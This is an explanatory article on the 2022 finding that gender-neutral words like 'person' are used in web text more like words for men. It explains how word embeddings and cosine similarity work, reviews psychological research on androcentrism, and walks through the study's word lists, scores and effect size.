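# Androcentrism in language models: the finding that "people" means "men" in web text, and what it implies

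## Background: how a word's meaning is measured from text

In *Based on billions of words on the internet, people = men*, Bailey, Williams and Cimpian (2022) reported that writers use gender-neutral words such as "person" more like words for men than like words for women, based on more than 630 billion words of mostly English web text. They took this as evidence that the shared concept of a person leans towards men. Psychologists call this pattern androcentrism, which means treating men as the standard human being and women as a special, gendered case.

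Bailey and Cimpian, psychologists at New York University, and Williams, a linguist at Facebook's AI research laboratory, used a computer to measure how similarly people use different words in 630 billion words of text. They treated similarity of use as a stand-in for similarity of meaning, so the value of their finding depends on how good a stand-in it is.

### Meaning from context

The method relies on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that words that occur in similar contexts have similar meanings. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, traces its philosophical origins to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that a word's meaning is its use in the language. The linguist Zellig Harris stated the hypothesis in 1954, and in 1957 J. R. Firth wrote the version people still quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps."

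Suppose someone says, "Each morning, Joe boiled water in the balak for tea." A listener who has never heard the word "balak" will guess that it means something like "kettle", because "boiled", "water" and "tea" often appear near "kettle".

The example comes from an experiment by McDonald and Ramscar (2001), *Testing the Distributional Hypothesis*. They made up 20 words and wrote two short paragraphs for each, using the word four times in each paragraph. One of the "balak" paragraphs contained words that typically accompany "kettle", such as "boiled", "blackened" and "electric". The other described a balak dispensing tea at every table of a hotel restaurant, which suggests an urn. Twenty volunteers read one paragraph for each word and rated from 1 to 7 how similar the thing described was to, for example, a kettle or an urn. Their ratings followed the paragraph they had read, so four uses of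 a word were enough to shift its apparent meaning.

The paragraphs also describe scenes, so a reader who knows what people do with kettles could work out the answer without relying on which words occur together. McDonald and Ramscar partly addressed this objection. For a set of rare but real words, such as "samovar", they counted which words appeared within five places on either side, both in their paragraphs and in samples from a 100-million-word collection of British English. They then compared those counts with the counts for words like "kettle" and "urn". The counts alone produced the same kind of shift. This shows that the text contains the information, but not that readers rely on it.

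### Two ways to learn an embedding

Counting of this kind turns a word into numbers. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, puts the counts in a table with a row and a column for every word. Each cell holds the number of times the row word appears near the column word. The row for "kettle" would have high numbers under "boiled" and "tea" and low ones under "parliament". These rows are very long, so a word embedding packs much the same information into a shorter list, or vector, of perhaps 300 numbers. The individual numbers have no obvious meaning, but words with similar contexts get similar lists.

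Bailey and colleagues mainly used embeddings from fastText, a program by Facebook's researchers. Mikolov, Grave and colleagues (2017), in *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations*, describe how they trained them. The program moves through the text and, at each position, tries to predict the word there from its neighbours. Every word has two vectors, one for its role as the word to predict (v) and one for its role as a neighbour (u). The score of a candidate word w in a context C is the average of its match with each neighbour w′:

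score(w, C) = (1 / |C|) × Σ u(w′) · v(w)

Here |C| is the number of neighbours, and the dot means multiplying two vectors number by number and adding the results. Training adjusts the vectors so that the word that was actually in the gap scores higher and ten words drawn at random score lower. Because "kettle" and "teapot" must both score well beside "boiled" and "tea", their vectors become more similar over billions of repetitions.

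fastText can also look inside words. Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*, gave vectors to short sequences of letters and built each word's vector from the sum of its pieces. This lets the program produce an embedding even for a word that never occurred in its training text.

Stanford NLP's *GloVe* describes a program, also called GloVe, that first goes through the whole collection of text once and records how often each pair of words occurs together. It then fits vectors to the finished table so that the dot product of two words' vectors is close to the logarithm of their probability of occurring together. The method is based on the idea that ratios of these probabilities carry meaning. "Ice" occurs with "solid" more than "steam" does, and "steam" occurs more with "gas". Both occur often with "water" and seldom with "fashion". Dividing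 the probabilities for "ice" by those for "steam" therefore gives a large ratio for "solid", a small one for "gas", and ratios near 1 for "water" and "fashion". Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference between logarithms, the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" reflects this contrast.

GloVe learns from totals for the whole collection, while fastText learns from one small window of text after another. Bailey and colleagues repeated their studies with GloVe embeddings, which is a useful check because a pattern that appears under both procedures is unlikely to be a quirk of one of them. It is a weaker check on whether the pattern holds in the language itself, because both sets of embeddings came from the same public archive of web pages.

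### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is to measure how closely they point in the same direction. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line is the dot product again. In the bottom line, |a| is the length of vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The formula divides by the lengths because, as Singh notes, the size of the dot product depends partly on them.

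In a made-up example with only two numbers per vector, "kettle" is (3, 4) and "teapot" is (4, 3). Their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has a length of √(9 + 16) = 5, so their cosine similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If "teapot" were (8, 6), the dot product would double to 48 and the length of "teapot" would double to 10, so the cosine similarity would still be 0.96. An unrelated word at (−4, 3) would have a cosine similarity of 0 with "kettle", because their dot product is −12 + 12 = 0.

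Real embeddings need the same arithmetic with 300 numbers. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two words have identical contexts and 0 that their contexts are unrelated. Bailey and colleagues give some real fastText scores for the word "scientist":

| Compared with "scientist" | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| "researcher" | 0.767 |
| "smart" | 0.204 |
| "instead" | 0.036 |

The scores fall in the expected order. People use "scientist" and "researcher" almost interchangeably, "scientist" and "smart" only occasionally in the same settings, and "scientist" and "instead" in quite different ones. The scores are mostly useful for comparisons, such as whether one word is closer to a second than to a third, and a score of 0.204 does not mean that two words are "20 percent the same".

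A high score also does not make two words synonyms. Stanford NLP points out that "man" and "woman" are similar because both describe human beings, yet people often treat them as opposites. A single number cannot express both facts. Boleda likewise describes the measure as picking up both related and similar words, and it does not separate the two.

### The text behind the numbers

The text came from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to copy web pages and give the copies away. Common Crawl (2016) described its monthly releases as "sample snapshots of the web", so even a very large release is far from the whole internet.

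The fastText embeddings come from Common Crawl's May 2017 snapshot of the web. According to *May 2017 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2017), the snapshot holds more than 2.96 billion pages and over 250 tebibytes, and about 40 percent of its addresses had already appeared in the April release. To find new pages, Common Crawl started from the 25 million highest-ranked sites and added about 500 million addresses, most within three links of those sites' home pages, so prominent sites were more likely to be included than obscure ones.

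Much of the data is page code. The plain text came to roughly 24 terabytes in many languages, according to *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages* (2018). Mikolov and colleagues kept only the English documents and removed low-quality text and duplicate sentences, which left 630 billion words. A legal notice repeated word for word on a million pages therefore counts once. The embeddings reflect the range of sentences people write more than how often anyone reads them.

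Common Crawl does not document its contents, so the kinds of text it contains are only roughly known. Bailey and colleagues cite an examination of a 2019 version in which patent filings, news coverage and scientific papers were among the most common sources. The text also includes travel blogs and personal websites.

### From embeddings to language models

The output of fastText is a table with one fixed vector for each word. The larger files on the project's download page, *English word vectors*, contain 2 million words. The vector for "mouse" is therefore the same whether the sentence concerns an animal or a computer accessory, an example Boleda uses to show the limits of the approach.

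A language model contains such a table and uses it to predict text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, after "so long and thanks for", the word "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" has 0.33. To write, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token first receives an embedding from the table. The layers of a neural network then change that embedding based on the other tokens, so "mouse" gets a different vector next to "cheese" than next to "keyboard".

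Some models learn instead by masked prediction, in which the training program hides a word in a text and the model predicts it from the words on both sides. For instance, it might hide "delicious" in a text that includes "lunch was delicious". BERT, the most widely used model of this type, was trained to predict 15 percent of the tokens in its text. Jurafsky and Martin explain that such models are good at representing words in context, but that people do not use them to generate text.

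The models behind today's chatbots learn to predict the next token in text. For open models, most of that text again comes from Common Crawl. The makers of closed models do not publish the details. The open model Llama 3.1 405B was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the fastText embeddings were trained on.

This first stage of training produces a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with suitable responses. They then show it pairs of responses and train it towards the kind that a person or another model preferred. Finally, they reward it for correct answers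 to problems that a computer can check, such as maths problems. Any of these stages can change how a model writes about people, so a pattern in web embeddings may not reappear in an assistant's answers.

### Masculine generics and collective concepts

Using one fixed vector per word is awkward for "mouse" and more so for "he" and "man". English speakers sometimes use these words as masculine generics, male words for a person of unknown gender or a mixed group, as in "every driver must carry his licence" or "the history of man". The single vector for "he" therefore blends sentences about a particular man with sentences about anybody. Some of the similarity between "he" and "person" could come from this grammatical convention, regardless of what the writers think about men and women.

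Bailey and colleagues set out to measure collective concepts. A collective concept is a concept as it appears in the pooled language of a community, as distinct from what any one member thinks. The term draws on the sociologist Émile Durkheim and the psychologist Serge Moscovici, who wrote about ideas that characterise a whole community and go beyond the thoughts of its individual members. For example, millions of people wrote the sentences used to produce the embedding of "kettle", and perhaps none of them associates kettles with tea, steam and electricity in exactly the proportions found in the embedding. Bailey and colleagues hold that collective concepts both reflect and reinforce shared ways of thinking.

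Someone who posts every day contributes far more to the pooled text than someone who never writes online. Jurafsky and Martin also note that writers in the United States and other developed countries produce a disproportionate share of the text used to train language models.

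## Androcentrism: men as the standard human being

Psychologists looked for androcentrism in individuals decades before anyone measured it in billions of words of text. *Is Man the Measure of All Things?* (Bailey, LaFrance and Dovidio, 2019) defines androcentrism as a tendency to centre society on men's needs, priorities and values and to marginalise women. Most experiments concern one part of it, the treatment of men as the standard human being. They test the people = men hypothesis, that the concept of a person overlaps more with the concept of a man than with the concept of a woman.

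### Where the idea came from

The American sociologist Lester Ward used the term "androcentric theory" in *Pure Sociology* (1903) for the common belief that the male sex is primary in nature and the female secondary. Ward rejected this belief and argued that the female sex came first. Charlotte Perkins Gilman, a feminist writer who admired Ward, applied the word "androcentric" to society in *The Man-Made World* (1911). She argued that men had monopolised activities open to any human being, such as government and industry, and that people had come to mistake the masculine for the human.

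In *The Second Sex* (1949), the philosopher Simone de Beauvoir observed that the concept "man" can mean a male or a human being, while "woman" means only a female, whom people define by her difference from men. According to *Anonymously male* (Bailey and LaFrance, 2016), the psychologist Sandra Bem argued in *The Lenses of Gender* (1993) that people see men's bodies, thoughts and experiences as more normal than women's. Experimenters can test this claim about perception, for instance by asking people to picture a typical person.

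### How it differs from hostility, stereotypes, numbers and grammar

Bailey and LaFrance separate androcentrism from the belief that men are better than women. A car engineer who runs crash tests only with male dummies treats men as the standard but may still think highly of women. However, the two attitudes often occur together. In *Investigation of gender bias in the mental imagery of faces*, Kunst, Juettemeier and colleagues (2023) gave students in six countries one questionnaire on hostility to women and another on explicit androcentrism, with items such as "Men should be more central to society than women". The correlation between the two ranged from 0.43 in Ghana to 0.72 in Pakistan. Both questionnaires measure openly stated beliefs, and a person who rejects every item may still picture a man on hearing "a pedestrian".

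A gender stereotype is a belief that a trait or activity belongs more to one gender than to the other, such as the belief that nurses are women or that engineers are men. Androcentrism concerns the gender people assume for someone they know nothing about, such as a passer-by. In TheScienceBreaker's *Women are human too but not according to the internet*, Bailey similarly distinguishes linking men with jobs such as doctor or lawyer from linking men with humanity.

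If nine of ten people in a job are men, women are under-represented, and picturing a man when the job comes up is a reasonable guess. People show a male default when they picture men more often than men's share of the job would predict. Bailey, Dovidio and LaFrance (2021), in *"Master" of None*, tested 341 people, some before and some after Yale University changed the title of a leadership post from "master" to "head". Students who knew the post as "master" named a man as an example more often than the actual share of men would predict. They also recognised the faces of men who had held the post more accurately than those of women. Neither bias appeared among students who knew the post as "head". Because the two groups were students at different times, other changes at Yale could have contributed to the difference.

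The Yale result suggests that part of the bias comes from masculine generics such as "master". Finnish and Turkish help to separate the effect of these words from androcentrism, because neither language has separate words for "he" and "she". *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, a review of research on gender-neutral language, reports that people still associate the Finnish and Turkish pronouns with men more than with women, which the male meaning of a word cannot explain. It also describes this bias for neutral nouns such as "the applicant".

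### How power and categorization could produce a male default

In a paper published online in 2018, Bailey, LaFrance and Dovidio wrote that psychologists knew relatively little about the immediate causes of androcentrism. They argue that it requires both social power and the ordinary mental process of sorting things into categories.

People see some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin seems a better example of a bird than a penguin does, and psychologists call the clearest example the prototype. A member can seem typical because people come across it often, as they do robins, or because it has the features that most members share, such as flying and singing. It can also seem typical because it comes close to an ideal. For example, something with no calories is a good example of "diet food" even if hardly anyone eats it.

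The account contains a possible pathway to androcentrism for each of these:

- **Men appear more often as examples.** Women are half the population, but someone who mostly sees men in news reports and textbooks will more easily call a man to mind as an example of a person. Kunst and colleagues point to research on categories that have nothing to do with people, in which seeing some examples too often led participants to regard those examples as the norm.
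- **Masculinity is closer to the ideal.** If a culture admires independence in a person and also considers it a masculine quality, a man will seem a better example of a person, however many men there are.
- **Masculinity is more common.** This pathway concerns features and not the number of men. For example, if both sexes wear trousers but mostly women wear skirts, the clothing that people once thought of as men's is the more widespread, and a typically dressed man resembles more of the population than a woman in a skirt does.

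Power affects what goes into this process. Men occupy most of the positions that people see and hear about. Lei, Leshin and colleagues note in *How Race and Gender Shape the Development of Social Prototypes* that as of 2020 every president of the United States had been a man. A group with high status also has more say over which qualities count as admirable. People can then come to see men as typical humans, much as they see robins as typical birds, without any hostility toward women. *"Broad" Impact*, a study of how people perceive psychology journals about gender, summarises the account by saying that because men have more power and status, people categorize in ways that privilege men's experiences.

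A male default can also help preserve the imbalance of power that produced it. *Kids and Girls* (Leshin, Benitez and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which participants who had come to see men as more typical of a profession were more likely to choose male candidates for jobs in it.

Once people have a norm, they tend to mention departures from it. Linguists call the plain form of a word unmarked and the form with something added marked. "Lion" is unmarked and can cover both sexes, while the marked form, "lioness", covers only females. Knutson, in *Challenging the Masculine Generic*, describes the feminine as the marked gender in the grammar that English inherited from the Indo-Europeans, and the masculine as the unmarked or generic one. Speakers similarly mark people who are unexpected in a category, as in "woman doctor" and "male nurse". If the category is "person", androcentrism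 implies that the unexpected member will be a woman. Researchers do something similar when they describe sex differences as women departing from men, a habit for which Bailey and LaFrance cite several studies.

The pathways can operate together or separately, and they lead to different predictions. If the default comes from how often men appear as examples, it should be strongest in categories made up mostly of men and in people who meet many men, and it should weaken when people see more women. If it comes from an ideal, it should be stronger for admired groups than for despised ones. If it comes from masculine features seeming more widespread, people should more readily see a woman as an ordinary person when she does something masculine than when she does something feminine.

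Two simpler explanations do not involve power. People may keep an accurate count of the men and women they come across, in which case their guesses should match the real proportions. The excess of male examples at Yale is evidence against this, at least where the title was "master". Or people may tend to think of their own gender. A mostly male sample would then appear to have a male default even if men and women shared no such default.

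### Picturing a typical person

In 1980 Jeanette Silveira proposed that people link "person" with "male" in both directions. They are more likely to assume that an unknown person is male than female, as when someone hears that "somebody called" and pictures a man. They are also more likely to see a man than a woman as simply a person, as when a witness reports "a person" after seeing a man but "a woman" after seeing a woman.

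Mykol Hamilton ran three studies with 199 college students in 1991. When the students referred back to a character, they were more likely to use a neutral term such as "person" if the character was male than if the character was female. Hamilton also asked students to imagine the most typical person they could, name that person and write about them. Bailey and LaFrance report that 75 percent described a man. In 1995, Merritt and Kok gave readers written descriptions of a person whose gender was left open, and found that the readers also tended to assume a man.

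Alice Eagly and Mary Kite used a less direct method in 1987. For each of a range of nationalities, some participants rated the personality of the whole group (the British, for example), others rated its men, and others rated its women. The ratings for the whole group were closer to those for its men than to those for its women. Participants did not have to name or picture an individual, so the result does not depend on which example came to mind first. It could still reflect exposure, if people abroad know a country mainly through its male politicians and soldiers.

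Bailey and LaFrance describe an earlier experiment of theirs in which participants chose one photograph to represent humanity to an alien race. The instructions called humanity "mankind", "human" or "man or woman". Participants chose a man more often after "mankind" or "human" than after "man or woman", and replacing "mankind" with "human" made less difference than naming both sexes. A male bias is expected after "mankind", which is a masculine generic, but "human" has no male meaning in modern English.

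*Anonymously male* concerns the pictures that social media sites give to users who have not uploaded one. In the first of its two studies, 50 people rated ten such icons on a scale from 0 (woman) to 100 (man), with 50 as neutral. The eight icons that were supposed to be neutral averaged 58.5. Most of the lean towards male came from Instagram's icon at 63, Google+'s at 69 and LinkedIn's at 80. Ratings of the other five did not differ reliably from 50. The icons rated as male tended to be grey human silhouettes, while those rated as neutral tended to be colourful symbols. The designers may therefore have drawn men, and the ratings cannot separate that explanation from viewers seeing neutral drawings as male.

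In the second study, participants looked at a grid of twelve icons, then imagined "a typical person" other than themselves and gave that person a name and a hobby. The survey asked for the person's gender only after that. Among the 561 people in the analysis, 69 percent had imagined a man. The figure was 93 percent for male participants and 46 percent for female participants, which is not reliably different from an even split.

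Bailey and LaFrance also used the grid to test whether seeing more women weakens the default. Half the participants saw seven male icons, one female and four neutral, and the other half saw four of each. The balanced grid made little difference to political liberals, who imagined a man 65 percent of the time with it and 68 percent with the mostly male grid. Conservatives imagined a man more often with the balanced grid (81 percent against 68), which Bailey and LaFrance interpret as resistance to a change in the usual order. The statistical evidence that the two groups reacted differently is modest (p = 0.033), and a brief look at twelve small pictures is a weak test of an explanation based on years of experience.

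### A shared default or a preference for one's own gender

The gap between 93 and 46 percent makes it hard to say what the typical-person task measures. Suppose that everybody has the same male default, worth d percentage points, and that men and women favour their own gender equally, by g points. Starting from an even split, the results would then be

men: 50 + d + g = 93

women: 50 + d − g = 46

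The solution is d = 19.5 and g = 23.5, so a shared male default and a preference for one's own gender would matter about equally. But the same figures would also result if there were no shared default, and men favoured their own gender by 43 points and women by only 4. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The second would still leave unexplained why women do not favour their own gender as much as men do.

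The participant's gender matters less in less direct tasks, because people are not choosing a representative. Bailey and LaFrance found no difference between men's and women's ratings of the icons, and they note that this is generally the pattern when a task involves rating traits or answering quickly.

In the implicit association test, participants sort words and names as fast as they can. In one block, male names share a response with words such as "person" and "human", and female names share the other response with words about gender. In another block, the pairings switch. People who are faster and make fewer mistakes with the first arrangement have a stronger link between men and "person", between women and gender, or both. The score combines the two links, so researchers cannot use it to measure either one separately.

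Bailey, LaFrance and Dovidio used such tests in a 2020 paper, *Implicit Androcentrism*, and found that people were faster to associate men than women with words for people. According to Kunst and colleagues, the effect was stronger among men. Burkins, Kurdi and Bailey repeated the finding in *Men as people, women as gendered*, in three studies with 1,627 participants. Both women and men linked "person" more with men and gender more with women, so a preference for one's own gender cannot explain the women's results.

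Burkins and colleagues also replaced the names with words for oneself and others. Men consistently linked "person" with words like "me" more than with words like "them". Women did the same in a pilot study, but in the two main studies they tended to link "person" more with words like "them". One possible reason is that, for a woman, seeing herself as a typical person conflicts with seeing men as typical people. The result for women is tentative because it differed between the pilot and the main studies.

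Speeded measures do not always show a bias in women. Redl and colleagues (2021), in *Male bias of a generically intended masculine pronoun*, tracked the eye movements of Dutch participants reading *zijn* ("his") in sentences about *iedereen* ("everyone"). The pronoun caused a male bias in men, while women accessed its generic meaning more easily. The bias did not appear when participants judged whole sentences afterwards, so the judgements alone would have suggested that the word was neutral.

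### How children come to it

If the male default comes from power and experience, young children should have less of it. Lei and colleagues asked 543 children in New York, aged 2 to 10, to pick pictures for a book that would teach a cartoon alien about people. Each child saw six faces, one man and one woman from each of three racial groups (Black, White and Asian), so a child choosing at random would pick any one face a sixth of the time.

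Boys mostly picked men and girls mostly picked women. In the first study, with 178 children, girls' preference for their own gender weakened with age, while boys' did not change. In a second study, with 365 children and different faces, children again strongly preferred their own gender. Apart from this preference, they were most likely to choose Asian women and girls, which a general male default would not predict.

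Leshin and colleagues cite similar evidence from children's writing and drawings. In a national writing competition in Britain, young girls mostly wrote about girls, but by age 12 they wrote about boys and girls equally, while boys still wrote about boys 75 percent of the time. In Brazil, girls aged 11 and 12 who had to draw a person drew a boy more often than boys drew a girl. Among adults in the typical-person task, men nearly always choose their own gender and women are evenly divided, which looks like the end of this development. Children therefore seem to start by favouring their own gender, and a male default appears as girls lose that preference and boys keep it.

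Girls might learn this partly from how adults talk. Leshin and colleagues showed 620 parents, nearly all of them mothers, photographs of two boys and two girls on a playground and asked them to describe each one aloud to their child. Parents used a neutral word such as "kid" in about 28 percent of descriptions of boys and 21 percent of descriptions of girls, and a gendered word such as "boy" or "girl" in 66 percent and 73 percent. The difference is only seven percentage points, but a child hears thousands of such descriptions.

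A second study recorded 192 parents and children talking through a picture book. Half the pages showed stereotypical behaviour, such as a boy digging for worms or a girl painting her nails, and half reversed it. The table gives the average number of times parents used each type of label.

| Picture | Neutral labels | Gendered labels |
|---|---|---|
| Boys and men, stereotypical | 1.44 | 4.41 |
| Girls and women, stereotypical | 0.94 | 5.12 |
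| Boys and men, counterstereotypical | 1.27 | 6.23 |
| Girls and women, counterstereotypical | 1.52 | 5.04 |

Parents called the girl digging for worms a "kid" more often than the boy painting his nails, so they were not simply using the neutral word for boys. This fits the idea that masculine behaviour seems normal for everybody. Alternatively, parents may mention gender more when anyone does something feminine, or may find it harder to call an unusual boy a typical kid. Leshin and colleagues did not test whether the parents' choice of words affects what their children believe.

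### Null results and reversals

The most direct contrary evidence comes from Kunst and colleagues, whose team included Bailey. They tried to measure the face people imagine without asking them to name or describe anyone. They blended photographs of men and women into one average face, then covered copies of it with random visual noise so that each copy looked slightly different. They showed 300 pairs of these images to each of 645 students in China, Ghana, Norway, Pakistan, Turkey and the United States, who chose the image in each pair that looked more like "a typical person". Adding together the noise from the images a student chose approximates the face the student had in mind.

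Kunst and colleagues expected male faces, but an image-recognition program classified the great majority as women in every country, and 40 human raters also saw them as more female than the starting images. The students' exposure to men among friends and acquaintances, their hostile sexism and their explicit androcentrism made no difference to the result.

In a second study, 115 Americans each produced separate faces for a person, a woman and a man. With the shared starting face removed, the "person" image correlated on average at 0.07 with the "woman" image and 0.01 with the "man" image. Almost all of the difference came from the women in the study, whose correlations were 0.12 and −0.01, compared with 0.03 and 0.02 for the men.

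These signals are weak. Many of the images contained little more information than random choices would have produced, so many participants may have had no clear face in mind. The starting face was also White, so the task may have measured how people imagine a White person. Still, the direction was the same in six countries and in the second study. Kunst and colleagues suggest that the default person may be male while the default face is female. Large eyes, for instance, are typical of women and of children of both sexes, whereas only some adult men have beards. Alternatively, androcentrism may be mainly a habit of language that a task without words does not bring out.

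Phills, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-region investigation of 'man' as default in attitudes*, looked for the default in people's feelings about groups. They analysed answers from 5,177 participants in more than 40 regions. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how warm, positive and favourable they felt towards groups such as politicians, male politicians and female politicians, and how much they liked them. To separate feelings about politicians from feelings about the sexes, Phills and colleagues subtracted each rating from the corresponding rating for people, men or women in general. They then tested whether participants' scores for politicians correlated more closely with their scores for male politicians or female politicians.

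In the table, a positive number means that attitudes to the group were closer to attitudes to its men. For the racial groups, the figures leave out participants who belonged to the group.

| Group | Difference in correlation | 99.5% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians | 0.09 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Black people | 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Police officers | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
| East Asian people | 0.01 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
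| Criminals | −0.01 | −0.04 to 0.03 |
| White people | −0.08 | −0.14 to −0.02 |

Phills and colleagues predicted a male default for all six groups. They found one for politicians and Black people, none for police officers, criminals or East Asian people, and the opposite for White people. All the effects were small. They had decided in advance to disregard any difference whose whole interval lay between −0.1 and 0.1. With all participants included, the difference for politicians was 0.07, and the upper end of its interval (0.04 to 0.10) only just reaches that limit.

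The result for criminals counts against the idea that people simply absorb how often they see men in a category. Men make up 93 percent of prisoners worldwide, yet feelings about criminals were no closer to feelings about male criminals than to feelings about female criminals. But attitudes are an indirect test, because someone may picture a man on hearing "criminal" and still dislike criminals of both sexes equally. The male default for politicians was stronger in regions that more strongly endorse traditional gender roles (a correlation of 0.43), which fits an explanation based on power. This analysis was exploratory, however, and the size of the relationship is uncertain. Participants in the United States had no male default for politicians, and in China feelings about politicians were closer to feelings about female politicians.

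Women made up 72 percent of the sample, and their answers also varied by group. White women's attitudes toward White people were 0.12 closer to their attitudes toward White women than toward White men. East Asian women's attitudes toward East Asian people were 0.16 closer to their attitudes toward East Asian men than toward East Asian women. The 180 Black women showed no reliable difference.

Phills and colleagues used ratings of "people" as a baseline for the other groups, but did not test whether attitudes to people in general are closer to attitudes to men or to women.

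## The 2022 study: words for people compared with words for men and women

Experiments on androcentrism rarely involve more than a few hundred people, a small sample for judging a concept that a whole community shares. Bailey and colleagues therefore tested the people = men hypothesis on text written by millions of people. Their first study, the most direct test, compares words for people in general, such as "person" and "somebody", with words for men and words for women. Their later studies use traits and verbs that describe people.

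### Why similarity and not a count of pronouns

They wrote the hypothesis as an inequality:

Sim(people, men) > Sim(people, women)

Sim is the similarity between two collective concepts, estimated from the cosine similarities between word embeddings. The equals sign in "people = men" is shorthand, because even a small difference in similarity would confirm the hypothesis.

Earlier researchers had counted pronouns in large collections of text and found that "he" outnumbers "she" in news coverage and published books. These counts are hard to interpret because writers may use "he" more often for several reasons: they think of people as male, they use "he" to mean anyone, or they write a lot about politicians and generals, most of whom have been men. The counts also leave out the word "person".

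Similarity depends on whether "he" shares more neighbouring words with "person" than "she" does. Suppose a collection contains ten times as many sentences with "he" as with "she", but both pronouns appear beside "walked", "decided" and "lives" in the same proportions. The two pronouns would be about equally similar to "person", despite the difference in frequency. Scientific American's *A 630-Billion-Word Internet Analysis Shows 'People' Is Interpreted as 'Men'* describes the technique as looking for how often two words appear together, which is only part of it. Two words that never share a sentence can still have similar embeddings if they share neighbours.

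Similarity does not completely avoid the problem of grammar, because using masculine words such as "he" generically can also bring them closer to "person". Bailey and colleagues addressed this with a separate check that left those words out.

Molly Lewis, a psychology researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that it was the first to examine the idea of men as default humans in this quantitative way. Earlier work with embeddings looked at narrower associations, such as men with work and women with family.

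### Choosing the words

The result depends on which words stand for each concept. Bailey and colleagues drew up their own first list of words for people. For the two gendered lists, they started from the dictionaries of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count, a program that sorts words in a text into categories. They removed words from areas with strong gender stereotypes, such as personal relationships and leadership. They dropped "aunt", for example, as too narrow. They then looked up each remaining word in WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and added synonyms and closely related words.

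Six coders who did not know the hypothesis rated how well each word fitted its concept, from 1 (not a good fit) to 9 (a good fit). Their agreement was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The *Supplementary online materials* to the article give the average rating of every word. Nine of the words for people received the maximum of 9.00, including "person", "someone" and "humanity". The lowest-rated was "citizenry" at 5.17, followed by "tribe" and "tribes" at 5.50. No word on any list was rated below 5, the midpoint of the scale, so Bailey and colleagues kept every word.

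The coders could also suggest words. Bailey and colleagues added the three that at least two coders had proposed: "beings" and "group" for people, and "femme" for women. Finally, they added obvious partners missing from either gendered list, such as "schoolgirls" to match "schoolboys" and "manhood" to match "womanhood".

| List | First version | Coders' suggestions | Missing partners | Final list |
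|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Men | 32 | 0 | 4 | 36 |
| Women | 33 | 1 | 4 | 38 |

The article gives the number of missing partners as seven, but it names eight, and the totals add up only with eight.

Most of the gendered words come in pairs, such as "he" and "she", "manly" and "womanly", or "lad" and "lass", but a few, such as "maiden" and "girly", are on the women's list without an equivalent on the men's. Every word on a list has the same weight in the averages that follow, however rare it is, so "lassie" counts for as much as "she". If the women's list contained more words from fairy tales or advertising, its average similarity to words like "person" could be lower for that reason alone.

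### Two scores for each word

Bailey and colleagues took the fastText embedding of each word and calculated the cosine similarity between every word for people and every gendered word. That makes 30 × 36 = 1,080 similarities with words for men and 30 × 38 = 1,140 with words for women. They then averaged these, so that each word for people (p) had two scores:

men's score of p = (1 / 36) × Σ cos(p, m)

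women's score of p = (1 / 38) × Σ cos(p, w)

The first sum runs over all the words for men (m) and the second over all the words for women (w). Dividing by the number of words corrects for the women's list being two words longer.

Here is a made-up example with three words for people and two words for each gender:

| | "he" | "guy" | Men's score | "she" | "gal" | Women's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
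| "person" | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "folks" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| "someone" | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The men's scores average 0.25 and the women's 0.23, a difference of 0.02. The average leans towards men even though "someone" leans slightly towards women. The example also shows why it helps to use several gendered words. "Folks" is informal, so it is much closer to "guy" and "gal" than to "he" and "she". If it were compared only with the pronouns, it would seem to have little to do with either gender.

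The real study produced 60 scores, two for each of 30 words. These scores are not independent of each other, because a word that is close to "man" is usually close to "woman" as well. In the example, both scores for "someone" are higher than both scores for "folks". Bailey and colleagues therefore used a multilevel model, which gives each word its own starting level:

score = starting level of the word + B × gender + error

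Gender is 1 for a men's score and 0 for a women's score, so B is the amount by which the men's score is higher for the same word. With two scores per word, B is the average of the differences in the last column, which is 0.02 in the example. The starting levels account for the differences between words like "someone" and "folks", which would otherwise hide the much smaller difference between the men's and women's scores.

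### The result and its size

The men's scores averaged about 0.16 and the women's about 0.14. Before rounding, the difference was B = 0.017, with a standard error of 0.004 (p < 0.001). The range within two standard errors of that difference is 0.009 to 0.025, entirely above zero. Words for people were more similar in use to words for men than to words for women, as the hypothesis predicts.

Both averages are low. Even "scientist" and "smart" score higher, at 0.204. Many unlikely pairs, such as "multitudes" with "mister", pull the averages down. The difference of 0.017 between the averages is also small on a scale that goes up to 1.

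The lean towards men probably did not appear in every word. A standard error of 0.004 across 30 words implies that the individual differences had a standard deviation of about 0.004 × √30 = 0.022, larger than their average of 0.017. If the differences followed a bell curve, roughly a fifth of the words for people would have been closer to the words for women than to the words for men. The finding is a tendency across the list and does not establish that any particular neutral word has a male meaning.

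Bailey and colleagues report an effect size of d = 0.465, meaning that the men's and women's scores differ by a little under half a standard deviation. They obtained d by running the same model on standardised scores. Dividing the raw difference of 0.017 by the scores' standard deviation, about 0.037, gives approximately the same value.

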